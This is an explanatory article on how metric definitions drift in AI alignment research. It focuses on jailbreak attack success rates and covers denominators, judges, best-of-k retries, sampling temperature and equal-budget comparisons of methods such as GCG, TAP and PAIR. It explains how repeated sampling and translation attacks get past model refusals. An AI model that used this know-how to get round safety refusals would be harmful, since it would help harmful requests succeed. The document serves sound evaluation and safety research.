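# Metric definition drift in AI alignment research and its effect on cumulative evidence

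## What a metric definition contains and how it changes between papers

AI alignment research studies how to make AI systems behave as their developers and users intend, and how to detect when they do not. Much of its evidence takes the form of metrics, which are numbers that summarise a model's behaviour or inner workings, such as how often it lies or complies with harmful requests. A metric's name does not determine how it is calculated, so two groups can each publish an "attack success rate" for the same model after counting different things. Metric definition drift is a change, between papers or over time, in how researchers compute a metric while its name stays the same.

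Drift matters mainly because researchers compare new models with last year's and pool results from several studies to reach firmer conclusions. Both practices assume that metrics with the same name measure the same thing.

### Constructs and operationalisations

A construct is the property that researchers want a metric to capture, such as honesty or robustness. An operationalisation is the procedure that turns the construct into a number. The two can differ greatly. Flake and Fried (2020) point out in *Measurement Schmeasurement* that psychologists have spent decades and thousands of studies on defining and measuring depression, yet doubts remain about both the instruments and the construct.

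Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, divide the distance between a concept and its measurements into four levels, following a scheme from the social sciences. Their running example is text that demeans social groups. The background concept includes every meaning people attach to the phrase. The systematised concept narrows it to an explicit definition, for instance a list of groups and a list of linguistic patterns such as equating a group with an animal. The measurement instruments apply that definition through annotators, written guidelines and a rule for adding up the counts. The measurements are the resulting numbers.

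Wallach and colleagues argue that machine learning researchers often go straight from the background concept to the instrument. One of their examples is regurgitation, a model's repetition of passages from its training data. Measuring it requires deciding whether a match of 30 tokens (words or word fragments) is enough or whether it must be 50. A team that doesn't state its threshold still sets one in its code, and the next team may set a different one.

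### The choices behind one name

At least six choices stand between a metric's name and its value.

| Choice | What it settles | Two versions that can share a name |
|---|---|---|
| Items tested | Which prompts, questions or tasks the model receives | Requests for weapons instructions; requests that merely touch on a sensitive topic |
| Denominator | Which cases enter the total | All responses; only non-empty responses |
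| Success test | What counts as a success, and which person, rule or model (the judge) decides | "Complied"; "did not refuse" |
| Baseline | Which reference point marks zero on the scale | A model with one component deleted; a model with that component's output replaced by its average |
| Aggregation rule | How single attempts combine into one score | One attempt per request; any success in ten attempts |
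| Sampling settings | How the model generates text, including how much randomness it uses | Always the likeliest next token; random draws |

The test items can matter as much as any part of the formula. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) inspected 160 "harmful" prompts from a large comparison of jailbreaks, the techniques that get a model to comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. One prompt asks for tips on using adult dating apps, so a model that gives sensible advice raises the attack success rate. Of the ten prompts about political activities, they judged that compliance would clearly violate OpenAI's policy in one case, was borderline in seven and clearly would not violate it in two.

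An invented example shows the effect of the denominator and the success test. A tester sends a model 20 harmful requests, once each. The model refuses 12, complies with 5 and returns nothing for 3.

| Rule | Calculation | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Complied, out of all responses | 5 / 20 | 25% |
| Complied, out of non-empty responses | 5 / 17 | 29% |
| Did not refuse, out of all responses | 8 / 20 | 40% |

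Counting empty replies as failures gives 25%, which is reasonable because an attacker who receives an empty reply has gained nothing. If a server fault caused the empty replies, they carry no information about the model, and it is reasonable to drop them, which gives 29%. Counting them as successes gives 40%. This happens with a simple judge that needs little compute, a program that searches for phrases such as "I cannot help" and counts everything else as a success.

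Real judges make this kind of error. Chouldechova and colleagues mention that the judge in a jailbreak study by Huang and colleagues flagged some responses as successes when they contained only a marker for an unknown word or for the end of the text. Huang and colleagues filtered those responses out. "Filtered out" can mean either scoring such responses as failed attacks, which gives 25% in the example, or removing them from the total, which gives 29%.

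### Four metric names

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful goals, or of attempts, for which a judge decides that the model complied. Chouldechova and colleagues call the name misleading because the figure is usually the fraction of goals met rather than the fraction of attacks that worked.

Loss recovered is a metric from interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Researchers use it to evaluate sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks that rewrite a model's internal activations as a few active features out of many. They put the rewritten activations back into the model and check how well it still predicts text. Loss recovered measures how much this closes the gap in prediction loss between a deliberately damaged model and the intact one.

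Some papers define a model's honesty score as how closely its statements match its beliefs, and others as how closely they match the truth. A model that sincerely repeats a common misconception scores well under the first definition and badly under the second.

Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches the computation that produced the output, and the word covers two unrelated measurements. Chain-of-thought faithfulness applies to the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. A tester might add a hint that changes the answer and check whether the text mentions it. Circuit faithfulness applies to a circuit, which is a subset of the model's internal components that researchers believe performs some task. The usual test is whether the circuit alone reproduces what the whole model does. A high score for a circuit is no evidence that the same model's written reasoning is faithful.

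### Why definitions change

Some changes are deliberate corrections, as when a researcher finds that the judge gives credit to junk responses and adds a filter to exclude them. The filter improves the metric, but the new figures are no longer comparable with the old ones, and a reader who misses the sentence about the filter will mistake the resulting drop in scores for progress in safety.

Other changes come from unnoticed differences in code. Wallach and colleagues describe a subtle bug that leaves one component out of a summed score. The result still looks normal, so only an audit of the instrument would reveal the omission. Metrics can also change without a bug. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed jailbreak papers and found that definitions of attack success rate were frequently ambiguous and that the accompanying code often omitted the computation. A second team that wants to use the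 same metric must then write its own version from a sentence or two of prose, and will decide details such as how to treat empty replies without realizing it is making a choice.

The remaining cause is forced substitution, which arises because many metrics depend on parts that their users do not control. If a company withdraws a model that served as judge, its users must choose another, and the replacement will apply a different threshold between compliance and refusal. Changing the judge weakens a comparison even when researchers expect little difference. When Chouldechova and colleagues repeated part of an earlier jailbreak evaluation without exactly the same judge, they declined to compare their result directly with the published result, although they thought the two judges would largely agree.

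### Drift, noise and real change

Two numbers can also differ because of sampling noise or because the model has changed. Noise is easier to separate from drift than a model change is. In the example, noise cannot explain the gap between the three figures because they all describe the same 20 responses, even though a 95% confidence interval around 25% runs from roughly 11% to 47% and contains all three. With 2,000 responses in the same proportions, the interval would shrink to about 23% to 27%, but the three rules would still give 25%, 29% and 40%.

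Chouldechova and colleagues make the same distinction between reliability (sampling variation) and validity (systematic mismeasurement), using an example from medicine. If researchers compare three-year survival under the standard treatment with two-year survival under a new one, adding more patients cannot make the comparison fair, because the quantities being estimated, which statisticians call estimands, differ.

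A real change in the model is harder to separate from drift, because the definition determines which changes affect the metric. Suppose the next version of the model refuses the same 12 requests and complies with the other 8. Compliance out of all responses rises from 25% to 40%, but the "did not refuse" figure stays at 40%. Suppose instead that engineers fix the fault behind the empty replies, and the model now refuses the three requests that produced them. The "did not refuse" figure falls from 40% to 25%, even though the model complies as often as before.

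Scoring the same outputs under both definitions isolates the effect of a change in definition, because any difference in the scores must come from the definitions. This only works if someone kept the outputs. Chouldechova and colleagues found that correcting results afterward is often infeasible unless researchers log their data in great detail, and they ran new experiments for their own case study because existing logs were not enough.

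### The jingle fallacy

Psychologists encountered this problem long before AI researchers did. The jingle fallacy is the assumption that two things are the same because they have the same name. Wikipedia traces the idea to the psychologist Edward Thorndike's *An Introduction to the Theory of Mental and Social Measurements* (1904). Truman Lee Kelley later described the converse error, the jangle fallacy, which is mistaking one thing for two because it has two names. His example was "intelligence" and "achievement". According to *Detecting jingle and jangle fallacies by identifying consistencies and variabilities*, both men blamed the fallacies on a vague connection between a theory and its operationalisation.

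Different psychological tests often share a name. *Psychological measures aren't toothbrushes* counts 19 different tests called "theory of planned behavior questionnaire" in one database, and 15 called "job satisfaction scale". Tests with the same name can also have little in common. *The jingle fallacy in comprehension tests for reading* describes two widely used tests of "reading comprehension" whose scores correlated at only 0.21 in one sample and 0.15 in another, so each test accounted for less than 5% of the variation in the other.

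The competitive reaction time task is a closer match to metric drift, because the test keeps its name while the scoring changes. Participants believe they are playing a speed game against another person, and that the winner of each round may punish the loser with a blast of noise. The opponent does not exist, and researchers measure aggression by the volume and duration of the noise that participants choose. The original version, from 1967, used electric shocks. Later researchers switched to noise because it was easier to use and raised fewer ethical problems.

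Researchers can compute different scores from the same raw data and give them the same name. *Press CRTT to measure aggressive behavior* (Elson, Mohseni and colleagues, 2014) lists some of the formulas they have used: the first round only, the average volume, volume multiplied by the square root of duration, volume multiplied by the logarithm of duration, and the number of very loud blasts. The formula sometimes changed between papers by the same author, often without a stated reason.

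Published counts of these methods differ widely. In 2014, Elson and colleagues mentioned at least 13 ways to calculate the score. *Toward a More Valid Assessment of Behavioral Aggression* (Lobbestael, Emmerling and colleagues, 2021) reports that Elson's later survey found 157 calculation strategies in 130 publications. Strategies outnumber publications because many papers report several. The 157 also include trivial variants, such as averaging over 25 rounds or over 30, so the figure overstates how many different things researchers measured. Still, most strategies appeared only once.

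The choice of score can change the conclusion. Elson and colleagues rescored an experiment in which 84 people had played either a gory or a harmless version of the same shooting game. Two of the 13 scores differed significantly between the groups. Players of the gory version more often chose very loud blasts, which suggest more aggression, but also very quiet ones, which suggest less, and the two tendencies cancelled out in the averages. The researchers added a count of quiet blasts to the 13 scores to explain why the averages differed so little between the groups.

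Some of the spread between scores in this case may be noise rather than an effect of the definitions. Elson and colleagues suggest that the task may be imprecise enough to yield false positives in small samples, and in the largest of the three experiments they rescored, with 214 participants, none of the 13 scores showed a significant effect. *The competitive reaction time task* (2019) argues that flexible scoring lets researchers test a wide range of hypotheses. That is a fair reason to have several scores, but not to treat them as interchangeable. Elson and colleagues concluded that the count of very loud blasts probably captures a different construct from the averages.

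### False consensus and false disagreement

False consensus is apparent agreement between papers that disappears once readers align the definitions, and false disagreement is apparent conflict that disappears in the same way. (Social psychologists use a similar phrase for something else, people's habit of overestimating how many others share their opinions.) The psychologist Jack Block wrote in 1995 that the jingle fallacy "suggests agreements that do not exist", in a passage that Improbable Research's *Science fallacies in the Jingle Jangle Jungle* (2020) reprints.

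The model from the earlier example can illustrate both. One team reports 25% for it and another reports 40% from the same 20 responses. This is a false disagreement, which either team could remove by adopting the other's rule. Now take a second model that complies with 8 requests, refuses 6 and returns nothing for 6. Its rate is higher than the first model's under either rule, at 40% against 25% for compliance and 70% against 40% for "did not refuse". But if its testers count compliance out of all responses and publish 40%, a reader who compares that with the first model's 40% under the "did not refuse" rule might conclude that the two models are equally vulnerable.

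False consensus is probably the harder of the two to catch, because matching numbers don't give people a reason to read the methods sections the way a published conflict does. Similarly, *Beyond redundancy* notes that psychology researchers have paid less attention to the jingle fallacy than to the jangle fallacy, partly because standard statistical tools make redundant measures relatively easy to detect.

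## How to check whether two numbers measure the same thing

Two numbers can match even when their definitions differ, so a reader needs to check the definitions before comparing the numbers. The reader can look for the formula first, then the code, then the appendix and any outputs that the researchers released, and record each choice in how the metric was defined and computed for both papers. The next step is to state in one sentence what each number estimates and compare the two sentences. The reader can then decide whether the numbers are comparable, convertible or neither.

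For example, two papers report different attack success rates for Llama 2, an open model from Meta, when no jailbreak is used. Chu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs*, asked it 160 forbidden questions and measured a rate of 31%. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent it 50 harmful requests and measured 0%. Zero successes in 50 attempts is compatible with a true rate of at most about 7%, so noise does not explain the gap.

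### Finding the computation

The first thing to compare is the formula, but it may not cover every case in a paper. Chu and colleagues define attack success rate as successful queries divided by total queries. For one of their 17 jailbreak methods, though, they generated 50 responses to each question and counted the question as a success if any of the 50 worked. If exactly one response in 50 worked for every question, the formula would give 2% and the rule they applied would give 100%. They explain this just below the formula, so a reader who copies only the formula will miss it.

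Two numbers with the same label can measure different things. Chouldechova and colleagues found "Top-1" used for two different calculations. One is the share of goals for which at least one version of the attack works. The other is the highest success rate that any single attack prompt achieves across all goals. If there are two attack prompts and each works on a different half of the goals, the first calculation gives 100% and the second gives 50%.

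A formula can also contain a mistake. Nguyen and colleagues used a judge that rates each response from 1 to 5 for how specific and how convincing it is. They rescale both ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, average them, and count a score above 0.5 as a success. They point out that the equation in the thesis their paper is based on leaves out the rescaling. Anyone who programmed that equation literally would average two ratings that are never below 1, so every response except a refusal would count as a success.

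The next place to look is the code. *SciCoQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) collects 92 real mismatches between papers and code, from 72 papers. In 55% of them the code did something different from what the paper described, and in the rest either the paper or the code left something out. Some of the mismatches concern evaluation code, but about half concern algorithms and training objectives. The sample came from bug reports and replication attempts, so it can't be used to estimate how common mismatches are. Some of the repositories were reimplementations by other people, and authors sometimes update their code after writing the paper, so it is worth checking who wrote the code and when.

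Language models can help with this search. The best models that Baumgärtner and Gurevych tested found 46.7% of the real mismatches. False alarms were less of a problem. In a sample of extra mismatches that the models reported, the researchers found that 94% of those from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 86% of those from GPT-5 were genuine, so a reported mismatch is worth checking. Newer models probably find more, but a report of no mismatches is still weak evidence that the paper and the code agree. The models did worst on steps that are in the code but missing from the paper, which would include an undocumented filter for empty replies.

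Chouldechova and colleagues found that many code releases omit the computation of the success rate, so a reader often has to rely on the released outputs and the appendix, which may contain the judge's instructions, the sampling settings and the test items. With the outputs, a reader can try each plausible rule for computing the rate until one reproduces the published figure. Without them, a reader can still rule out some definitions by arithmetic. Any share of 20 responses is a multiple of 5%, so if a paper reports 29% for 20 responses, the researchers must have dropped some of them or combined several runs. If the researchers released only totals, it may be impossible to learn more without running the experiment again.

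### Writing down the choices

For the two Llama 2 results, the record looks like this.

| Choice | Chu and colleagues | Nguyen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Items tested | 160 questions, ten in each of 16 categories of forbidden use | 50 requests from AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests |
| Denominator | All 160 questions | All 50 requests |
| Success test | GPT-4 assigns three labels, and all three must be positive | Qwen3-30B rates the response, and the score must exceed 0.5 |
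| Baseline | None | None |
| Aggregation rule | One response per question | One response per request |
| Sampling settings | The likeliest response | Random draws at a moderate setting (temperature 0.8) |
| Result | 31% | 0% |

The record should also identify the exact model tested. Nguyen and colleagues write "Llama 2-7B" for their main experiment and "Llama 2-7B-Chat" for a follow-up. The difference matters because the plain version lacks the chat version's safety training. They probably used the chat version throughout, since all 50 of the model's replies to the unmodified requests contained a standard refusal phrase. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) adds the benchmark version, computing budget and test date to the list of details to record. Where a paper omits a detail, "not stated" is a better entry than a guess, because the guess will look like a fact to the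 next person who uses the record.

### Stating each estimand in one sentence

*What Is Your Estimand?* argues that every quantitative study needs a precise definition of its estimand, the quantity it estimates, that does not depend on a statistical model. A sentence in plain words meets that standard.

Clinical researchers have a template for such sentences. *The Estimands Framework and Causal Inference* (2025) lists the template's five components: the population, the treatments, the endpoint, the summary measure and the intercurrent events. Intercurrent events happen during a trial and complicate its result. Examples in guidance from the FDA, the US medicines regulator, include patients stopping treatment or dying. All five components have counterparts in an attack success rate. The population is the set of requests that the test items represent, the treatment is the attack and the sampling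 settings, the endpoint is what the judge counts as success, and the summary measure is the aggregation rule. An empty reply is an intercurrent event, and researchers should state in the sentence how they handled it.

The two estimands might read as follows:

- Chu: the share of questions like these 160, with equal weight on 16 categories, to which Llama 2 gives the information requested in its likeliest response.
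- Nguyen: the share of requests like those in AdvBench to which Llama 2 gives a specific and convincing answer in one random response.

The vaguest words in both sentences are "like these" and "like those". Chouldechova and colleagues provide a way to make them precise by applying the four-level scheme used by Wallach and colleagues to jailbreaking. The top level is the attacker's broad goals, such as getting a model to do something unsafe. The second is a threat model, which turns those goals into a definition. The third is the test protocol, with its actual prompts, attacks and judge. The fourth is the resulting attack success rate.

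The threat model has three parts. The success criterion specifies which responses would really be undesirable. The distribution of goals specifies which harmful requests matter and how much weight each gets. The conditions cover the attacker's resources and constraints, for instance whether the attacker can develop the attack on the target model itself. In symbols, for one response per request:

- Estimand: α = Pr[s(R, P) = 1], where P is a request from the distribution of goals, R is the model's response, and s equals 1 if the response is truly undesirable.
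- Estimate: ASR = (1/n) × Σ J(Rᵢ, Pᵢ), where the sum runs over the n requests in the test and J is the judge's verdict of 0 or 1.

The estimate therefore uses the n test requests in place of the whole distribution of goals, and the judge J in place of the true criterion s. Two papers can use the same formula even though their goal distributions or true criteria differ.

Which distribution of outputs to measure depends on what the number is for. Wallach and colleagues distinguish outputs from typical use, which help show what an ordinary user will encounter, from outputs under deliberate attack, which are more useful for developing defences. A rate measured on one kind of output does not estimate the rate on the other.

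### Comparable, convertible or neither

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for meaningfully comparing two attack success rates. The first, conceptual coherence, requires that the estimands be worth comparing. The second, measurement validity, requires that each reported rate measure its estimand well. Comparing the two sentences tests conceptual coherence, but testing measurement validity requires evidence about the prompts and the judge.

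Their clinical analogy compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the standard one, and this comparison fails on coherence. Suppose the new treatment has no effect, and 40% of patients survive three years under either. If the same proportion of the remaining patients dies each year, about 54% are alive after two years. The new treatment then appears to be 14 points better, even though both survival rates may be accurate.

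A result can be converted to another measure if its records contain the data that measure requires. In the same analogy, the three-year trial followed its patients through the second year, so researchers can compute a two-year survival rate from its records and compare it with the new treatment's. They can't compute a three-year rate from the two-year trial because it has no third-year data. Similarly, a team testing attacks that saved ten responses per request can compute a one-shot success rate from them, but a team that saved one response per request cannot compute a best-of-ten rate without further assumptions.

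When the judges differ, the remedy is to score the same saved outputs under both definitions, which is called a bridge run. When the mix of test items differs, reweighting may be enough. If a paper gives success rates by category, a reader can compute the total for another mix by multiplying each category's rate by its new weight and adding the products. This works only for categories that both studies tested. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (Huang, 2026) labels a comparison "unsupported" if one of the systems has no results for a category in the intended mix.

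The two Llama 2 figures, as published, cannot be compared or converted into each other because the test items, the judge and the sampling settings all differ. A bridge run could remove only the difference between the judges.

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that using the same procedure is neither sufficient nor necessary for two numbers to measure the same thing. If a developer trained the newer of two models on the test questions, for example, an identical test no longer measures the same thing in both. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) likewise makes independence between the test data and the model a condition for generalizing from a score. Measuring the same thing can also require different procedures. A study of toxic speech in Canada needs one definition of toxicity but different test materials in English and French.

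Two numbers that measure the same thing may still be too close to rank. Huang compared the top ten entries on a leaderboard for software repair, which form 45 pairs. When Huang required a difference of at least two percentage points, only 5 pairs had a stable winner, 39 were too close to call, and 1 depended on how much weight each type of task received. After Huang adjusted for making 45 comparisons at once, no pair had a clear winner. These are tests of ability rather than alignment, but the arithmetic is the same. This check belongs last because greater precision doesn't help if the numbers measure different things.

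### When the test items do not fit the claim

The two Llama 2 results use the same formula, but the questions probably account for at least part of the gap between them. Chu and colleagues tested eight models without a jailbreak and found success rates from 31% for Llama 2 to 52% for Vicuna. The rates varied far more between question categories. On average, the models complied with 94% of questions in the "AI usage disclosure" category and 6% in the hate and harassment category. Six of the 16 categories had rates between 78% and 94%, which implies an average of about 15% for the other ten.

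This could mean that models are dangerously compliant in those six categories or, as Chouldechova and colleagues suggest, that many of the questions are as harmless as the one about dating apps. Two others in the same category are about how subscriptions to adult websites work and how adult performers manage their online presence. Two annotators had confirmed that every question violated its category, so human review did not prevent the problem.

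The political questions are harder to classify. Many begin with "Can you", so they ask whether the model is able to do something the policy forbids instead of asking it to do so. When asked whether it could generate policy proposals for a candidate, Llama 3, a later Meta model, replied with a request for more information, which Chouldechova and colleagues do not count as a violation. By their ratings, between one and eight of the ten political questions belong in the test, depending on how strictly one reads OpenAI's policy. They published a question-by-question analysis only for this category, so the number of unsuitable questions among the 160 remains uncertain.

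To see how this affects a safety claim, suppose that 100 of the 160 questions are harmful and the other 60 are harmless. Model A refuses every harmful question and answers every harmless one. Model B answers 30 harmful questions and 20 harmless ones.

| | Harmful questions answered | Harmless questions answered | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 of 100 | 60 of 60 | 60 / 160 = 38% |
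| Model B | 30 of 100 | 20 of 60 | 50 / 160 = 31% |

Model B gets the better score, even though only B helps with anything harmful. If one paper tested A and another tested B with the same questions, formula and judge, a reader would find no difference in their methods but would still draw the wrong conclusion. A developer could also lower A's score by training it to refuse questions about dating apps.

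Comparisons between categories can also mislead, because the questions in one category may be harder than those in another. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to giving a beginner's test in one subject and a graduate exam in another. A rate of 94% in one category and 6% in another may reflect the choice of questions more than which risk is greater. The comparison would make sense if the questions in each category came from real users, because the rates would then describe what happens in practice.

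Wallach and colleagues offer a set of checks for such problems, which they call lenses of validity. Content validity means that the test covers the concept and nothing else, so a test that includes the harmless questions lacks it. Discriminant validity means that a metric differs from metrics of other things. To check this for an attack success rate, one could measure how often each model answers sensitive but harmless questions. If the two rates rise and fall together across models, the attack success rate may mostly reflect willingness to discuss awkward subjects.

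A measure has hypothesis validity if its results agree with what people already know about the concept. A reader can sometimes check this from the published results alone. Jailbreaks are supposed to make models more compliant, but Chu and colleagues report a 39% success rate for Llama 3 without a jailbreak and an average of 29% with one. This drop is a reason to read the test questions, though it doesn't prove that the questions caused it. Three well-known jailbreak prompts from the internet had success rates of 2% or less on Llama 3, perhaps because the model had learned to refuse anything that contained them.

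### Whether consistency should come first

One could object that consistency is therefore a secondary concern. If every lab adopted the same 160 questions and the same formula, their numbers would be comparable but would still misstate how safe the models are. Agreement might even make matters worse by giving a bad metric the authority of a standard. Chouldechova and colleagues make a related point about HarmBench, a standard set of jailbreak tests. Its developers found that success rates fell as responses got longer, and recommended fixing the response length. But adding text to the end of a harmful answer should rarely make it harmless, so it is more likely that the judge's error rate depends on length. Fixing the length makes the numbers more consistent but doesn't correct the judge's errors.

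The objection is correct that a safety claim needs a test of the right thing, which consistency alone can't provide. But without consistency, it is very hard to find out what went wrong. Wallach and colleagues explain why in their account of convergent validity, the check that different instruments for the same concept give similar results. If two instruments share a definition and their results differ, at least one is faulty. If the definitions also differ, the cause could be the definitions, the instruments or both. The gap between 31% and 0% for Llama 2 is an example of the second case, so its cause remains unclear.

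Nguyen and colleagues tested a jailbreak that translates requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, then translates the responses back into English. It succeeded in 96.0% of cases according to a judge that searches for refusal phrases, but in 2.7% according to one that rates specificity and persuasiveness. As they note, the disagreement alone does not show which judge is wrong. They then read the final responses from one model and found that 31 of 50 merely repeated the request in English. Without a stated definition of success, we can't say whether the phrase search scored those 31 responses correctly. The scores are correct if success means "did not refuse" but wrong if it means "gave harmful help".

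This suggests that researchers should standardise a metric's definition before the judges and prompts used to measure it. Teams that share a definition but use different judges and prompts will sometimes disagree, which gives them a reason to look for errors. If they also share the judges and prompts, a flaw in either can skew all their numbers in the same direction without producing a disagreement to alert them.

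## Attack success rate: how attempts are counted

An attack success rate usually counts goals met rather than attempts that worked, so it can rise when the tester makes more attempts at each goal, even if the model and the attack stay the same. A definition of the metric is incomplete unless it states how repeated attempts combine into one score.

### One-shot and best-of-k rates

The one-shot rate is the share of goals met when the tester samples one response per goal. The best-of-k rate is the share met by at least one response when the tester samples k responses per goal.

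If each attempt at a goal succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

If the model refuses a request 99 times in 100 (p = 0.01), the chance of at least one success in 392 independent attempts (k = 392) is about 0.98, so this rule will almost certainly count the request as a success.

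The formula gives the rate for one goal. The rate for a whole test is the average of the rates calculated separately for each goal. Applying the formula to the average p can give a badly wrong answer, as two invented systems show. System A always complies with one fifth of the goals and never with the rest, while System B complies with each goal in one fifth of attempts.

| | One-shot rate | Best-of-10 rate |
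|---|---|---|
| System A | 20% | 20% |
| System B | 20% | 1 − 0.8^10 = 89% |

The one-shot rate does not distinguish system A, where an attacker gains nothing by retrying, from system B, where an attacker can get almost anything with some retries.

For a given one-shot rate, the best-of-k rate is highest when all goals are equally likely to succeed, as in system B. Real systems fall somewhere between A and B. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results for a model from the AI company Anthropic on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan. The benchmark tests prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that an AI system reads, such as an email or a web page. Attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every target had the same 4.7% chance on each independent attempt, the rates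 would be 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100. The much lower observed rate at 100 suggests that attacks succeed quickly on some targets and almost never on others, though attempts that closely resemble one another would also lower the rate.

Which rate is more useful depends on the attacker. Someone who runs an open model on their own computer can retry as often as they like, so a best-of-k rate with a large k describes the danger well. Someone who uses a company's service may lose their account after a few suspicious requests. A hidden instruction on a web page may have only one chance to influence each AI agent that visits.

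Researchers sometimes report the highest success rate that any single attack prompt achieved across all goals. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish between picking the winning prompt on the test goals and picking it on separate goals. Picking it on the test goals can inflate the reported rate, because the top score is partly luck. Suppose 50 attack prompts all have a true success rate of 20%, and a team tries each of them on 100 goals. The best of the 50 will typically score about 29%, but would score about 20% on new goals.

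### A comparison of 392 attempts with one

Huang and colleagues, whose jailbreak study used a judge that gave credit to some empty responses, also compared methods under different aggregation rules. On the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, they reported a success rate of 89% for their own method, Generation Exploitation, and 31% for an established method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG).

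Chouldechova and colleagues worked out from the study's description how each figure arose. For GCG, the researchers prepared an attack prompt for each goal over 500 steps and then sampled one response to the final version. For Generation Exploitation, they sampled eight responses under each of 49 sampling settings, which makes 392 responses per goal. A scoring model picked the most promising of the 392, and the judge ruled on that one. The 89% is therefore close to a best-of-392 rate, while the 31% is a one-shot rate. (It is slightly lower than a true best-of-392 rate, because the scoring model sometimes picks a failed response when a successful one exists.)

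With 392 attempts, an attack that succeeds on only 0.56% of responses would reach 89% if all goals were equally likely to succeed. This doesn't prove that GCG is the better method, because these figures don't show how it would do with 392 attempts. For a fairer test, Chouldechova and colleagues suggest taking 392 of the 500 intermediate prompts that GCG produces and counting a goal as met if any of them works.

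They also tested whether the sampling settings themselves made the model more vulnerable, as Huang and colleagues had claimed. They used the same 100 harmful requests and 49 settings, but sampled 49 responses for every combination of request and setting, so they could compute both a one-shot rate and a best-of-49 rate for each setting from the same outputs.

For the 13-billion-parameter chat model, the one-shot rate stayed near 20% under most settings and changed noticeably only at the highest temperatures, where sampling is most random. The best-of-49 rate rose as randomness increased because, although many requests became less likely to succeed at higher temperatures, more went from practically no chance of success to a small one.

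A small example shows why that matters so much. Take ten requests:

| | Success rate of each request | One-shot rate | Best-of-49 rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low randomness | Two at 100%, eight at 0% | 20% | 20% |
| High randomness | Two at 80%, eight at 5% | 20% | 94% |

An attack with a 5% chance of success per attempt has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 49 attempts, so nearly all of the eight requests that used to count as safe now count as successes.

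The rerun also weakens the comparison between the two methods. If Generation Exploitation succeeds about 20% of the time with one response, it may do worse than GCG (31%) on equal terms, although the two figures come from separate runs. In the smaller, 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, however, the one-shot rate rose more clearly with temperature, so the settings did have some effect of their own.

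### Retrying without a jailbreak

If retries account for much of a jailbreak's success, a tester might do nearly as well by repeating the plain request. Chu and colleagues had measured a 31% success rate for Llama 2 on 160 questions, with one response per question and no jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues asked the same questions, also without a jailbreak, but sampled 50 responses to each at a temperature of 2.0, a very random setting. They counted a question as a success if any response worked, and measured a rate of 83%.

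The best of the 17 jailbreak methods that Chu and colleagues tested reached 88% (± 4 points) on the same model, and most of the others were below 60%. Chouldechova and colleagues treat those figures as best of roughly 50 tries. They used a different judge, so 83% and 88% aren't directly comparable. But a reader who compared 88% with the published 31% would attribute a 57-point gain to the jailbreak, when repetition alone may account for most of it.

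The 83% does not measure harm either, because some of the 160 questions are harmless and each retry gives the judge another chance to flag a response wrongly. If a judge wrongly flagged 1% of responses at random, a model that never complied would have a best-of-50 rate of 39% and a best-of-392 rate of 98%.

The experiment does support requiring teams that report a best-of-k rate for a new jailbreak to show that the jailbreak beats k repetitions of the plain request.

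### Comparing methods under equal budgets

Giving every method the same number of attempts removes this source of false disagreement. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) re-evaluated 11 jailbreak methods this way. It counts attempts in target calls, where one call is one response from the model under attack. Each method gets at most B target calls per request, and testing stops at the first success. The metric, ASR@B, is the share of requests on which a method succeeds within B calls.

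This is a best-of-k rate with k = B, but the formula 1 − (1 − p)^k does not apply to the methods that use the model's earlier responses to write the next prompt, because their attempts are not independent.

Refusals, blocked responses and failed generations all count as calls, as do any responses a method collects while warming up. If a service returns several responses in one batch, each counts separately. Some methods have a fixed list of prompts and run out before they reach B, so He and colleagues report those methods at the length of their list.

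They chose to count target calls rather than computation because every method has to query the target, anyone can count the queries, and companies limit them. Outsiders generally can't find out how much computation a closed model uses.

In the main tests, each method had up to 100 calls against five models: two versions of Llama 3.1, two of OpenAI's open gpt-oss models, and GPT-4o. Eight methods did not run out of prompts, and the table shows average success rates for five of them on 100 requests from JailbreakBench, a standard test set. Each method's rank among the eight is in brackets. Best-of-N is the name of one method.

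| Method | 1 call | 5 calls | 30 calls | 100 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 40.4% (1st) | 83.8% (1st) | 97.8% (1st) | 99.4% (1st) |
| TAP | 16.4% (2nd) | 36.4% (2nd) | 59.6% (tied 2nd) | 71.6% (4th) |
| Best-of-N | 9.2% (3rd) | 27.2% (4th) | 59.6% (tied 2nd) | 78.6% (2nd) |
| Rainbow Teaming | 2.2% (6th) | 24.4% (6th) | 55.0% (4th) | 77.2% (3rd) |
| PAIR | 0.8% (8th) | 29.8% (3rd) | 43.0% (6th) | 54.4% (6th) |

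TAP beats Best-of-N by 9 points after five calls but loses by 7 after 100, so papers using these two budgets would reach opposite conclusions, each correct for its own budget. The same reversal appeared on a second test set, HarmBench. On the smaller Llama model, TAP led by 60.5% to 43.5% after five calls and trailed by 91.5% to 96.0% after 100.

Some of the other changes in rank reflect differences too small to mean much, such as the 1.4 points between Best-of-N and Rainbow Teaming at 100 calls. To check how much the results depended on the particular requests, He and colleagues randomly resampled the HarmBench requests 2,000 times for two of the models. The curves kept their overall shape, but the confidence intervals of some methods overlapped. This check does not cover variation from rerunning the attacks or using another judge.

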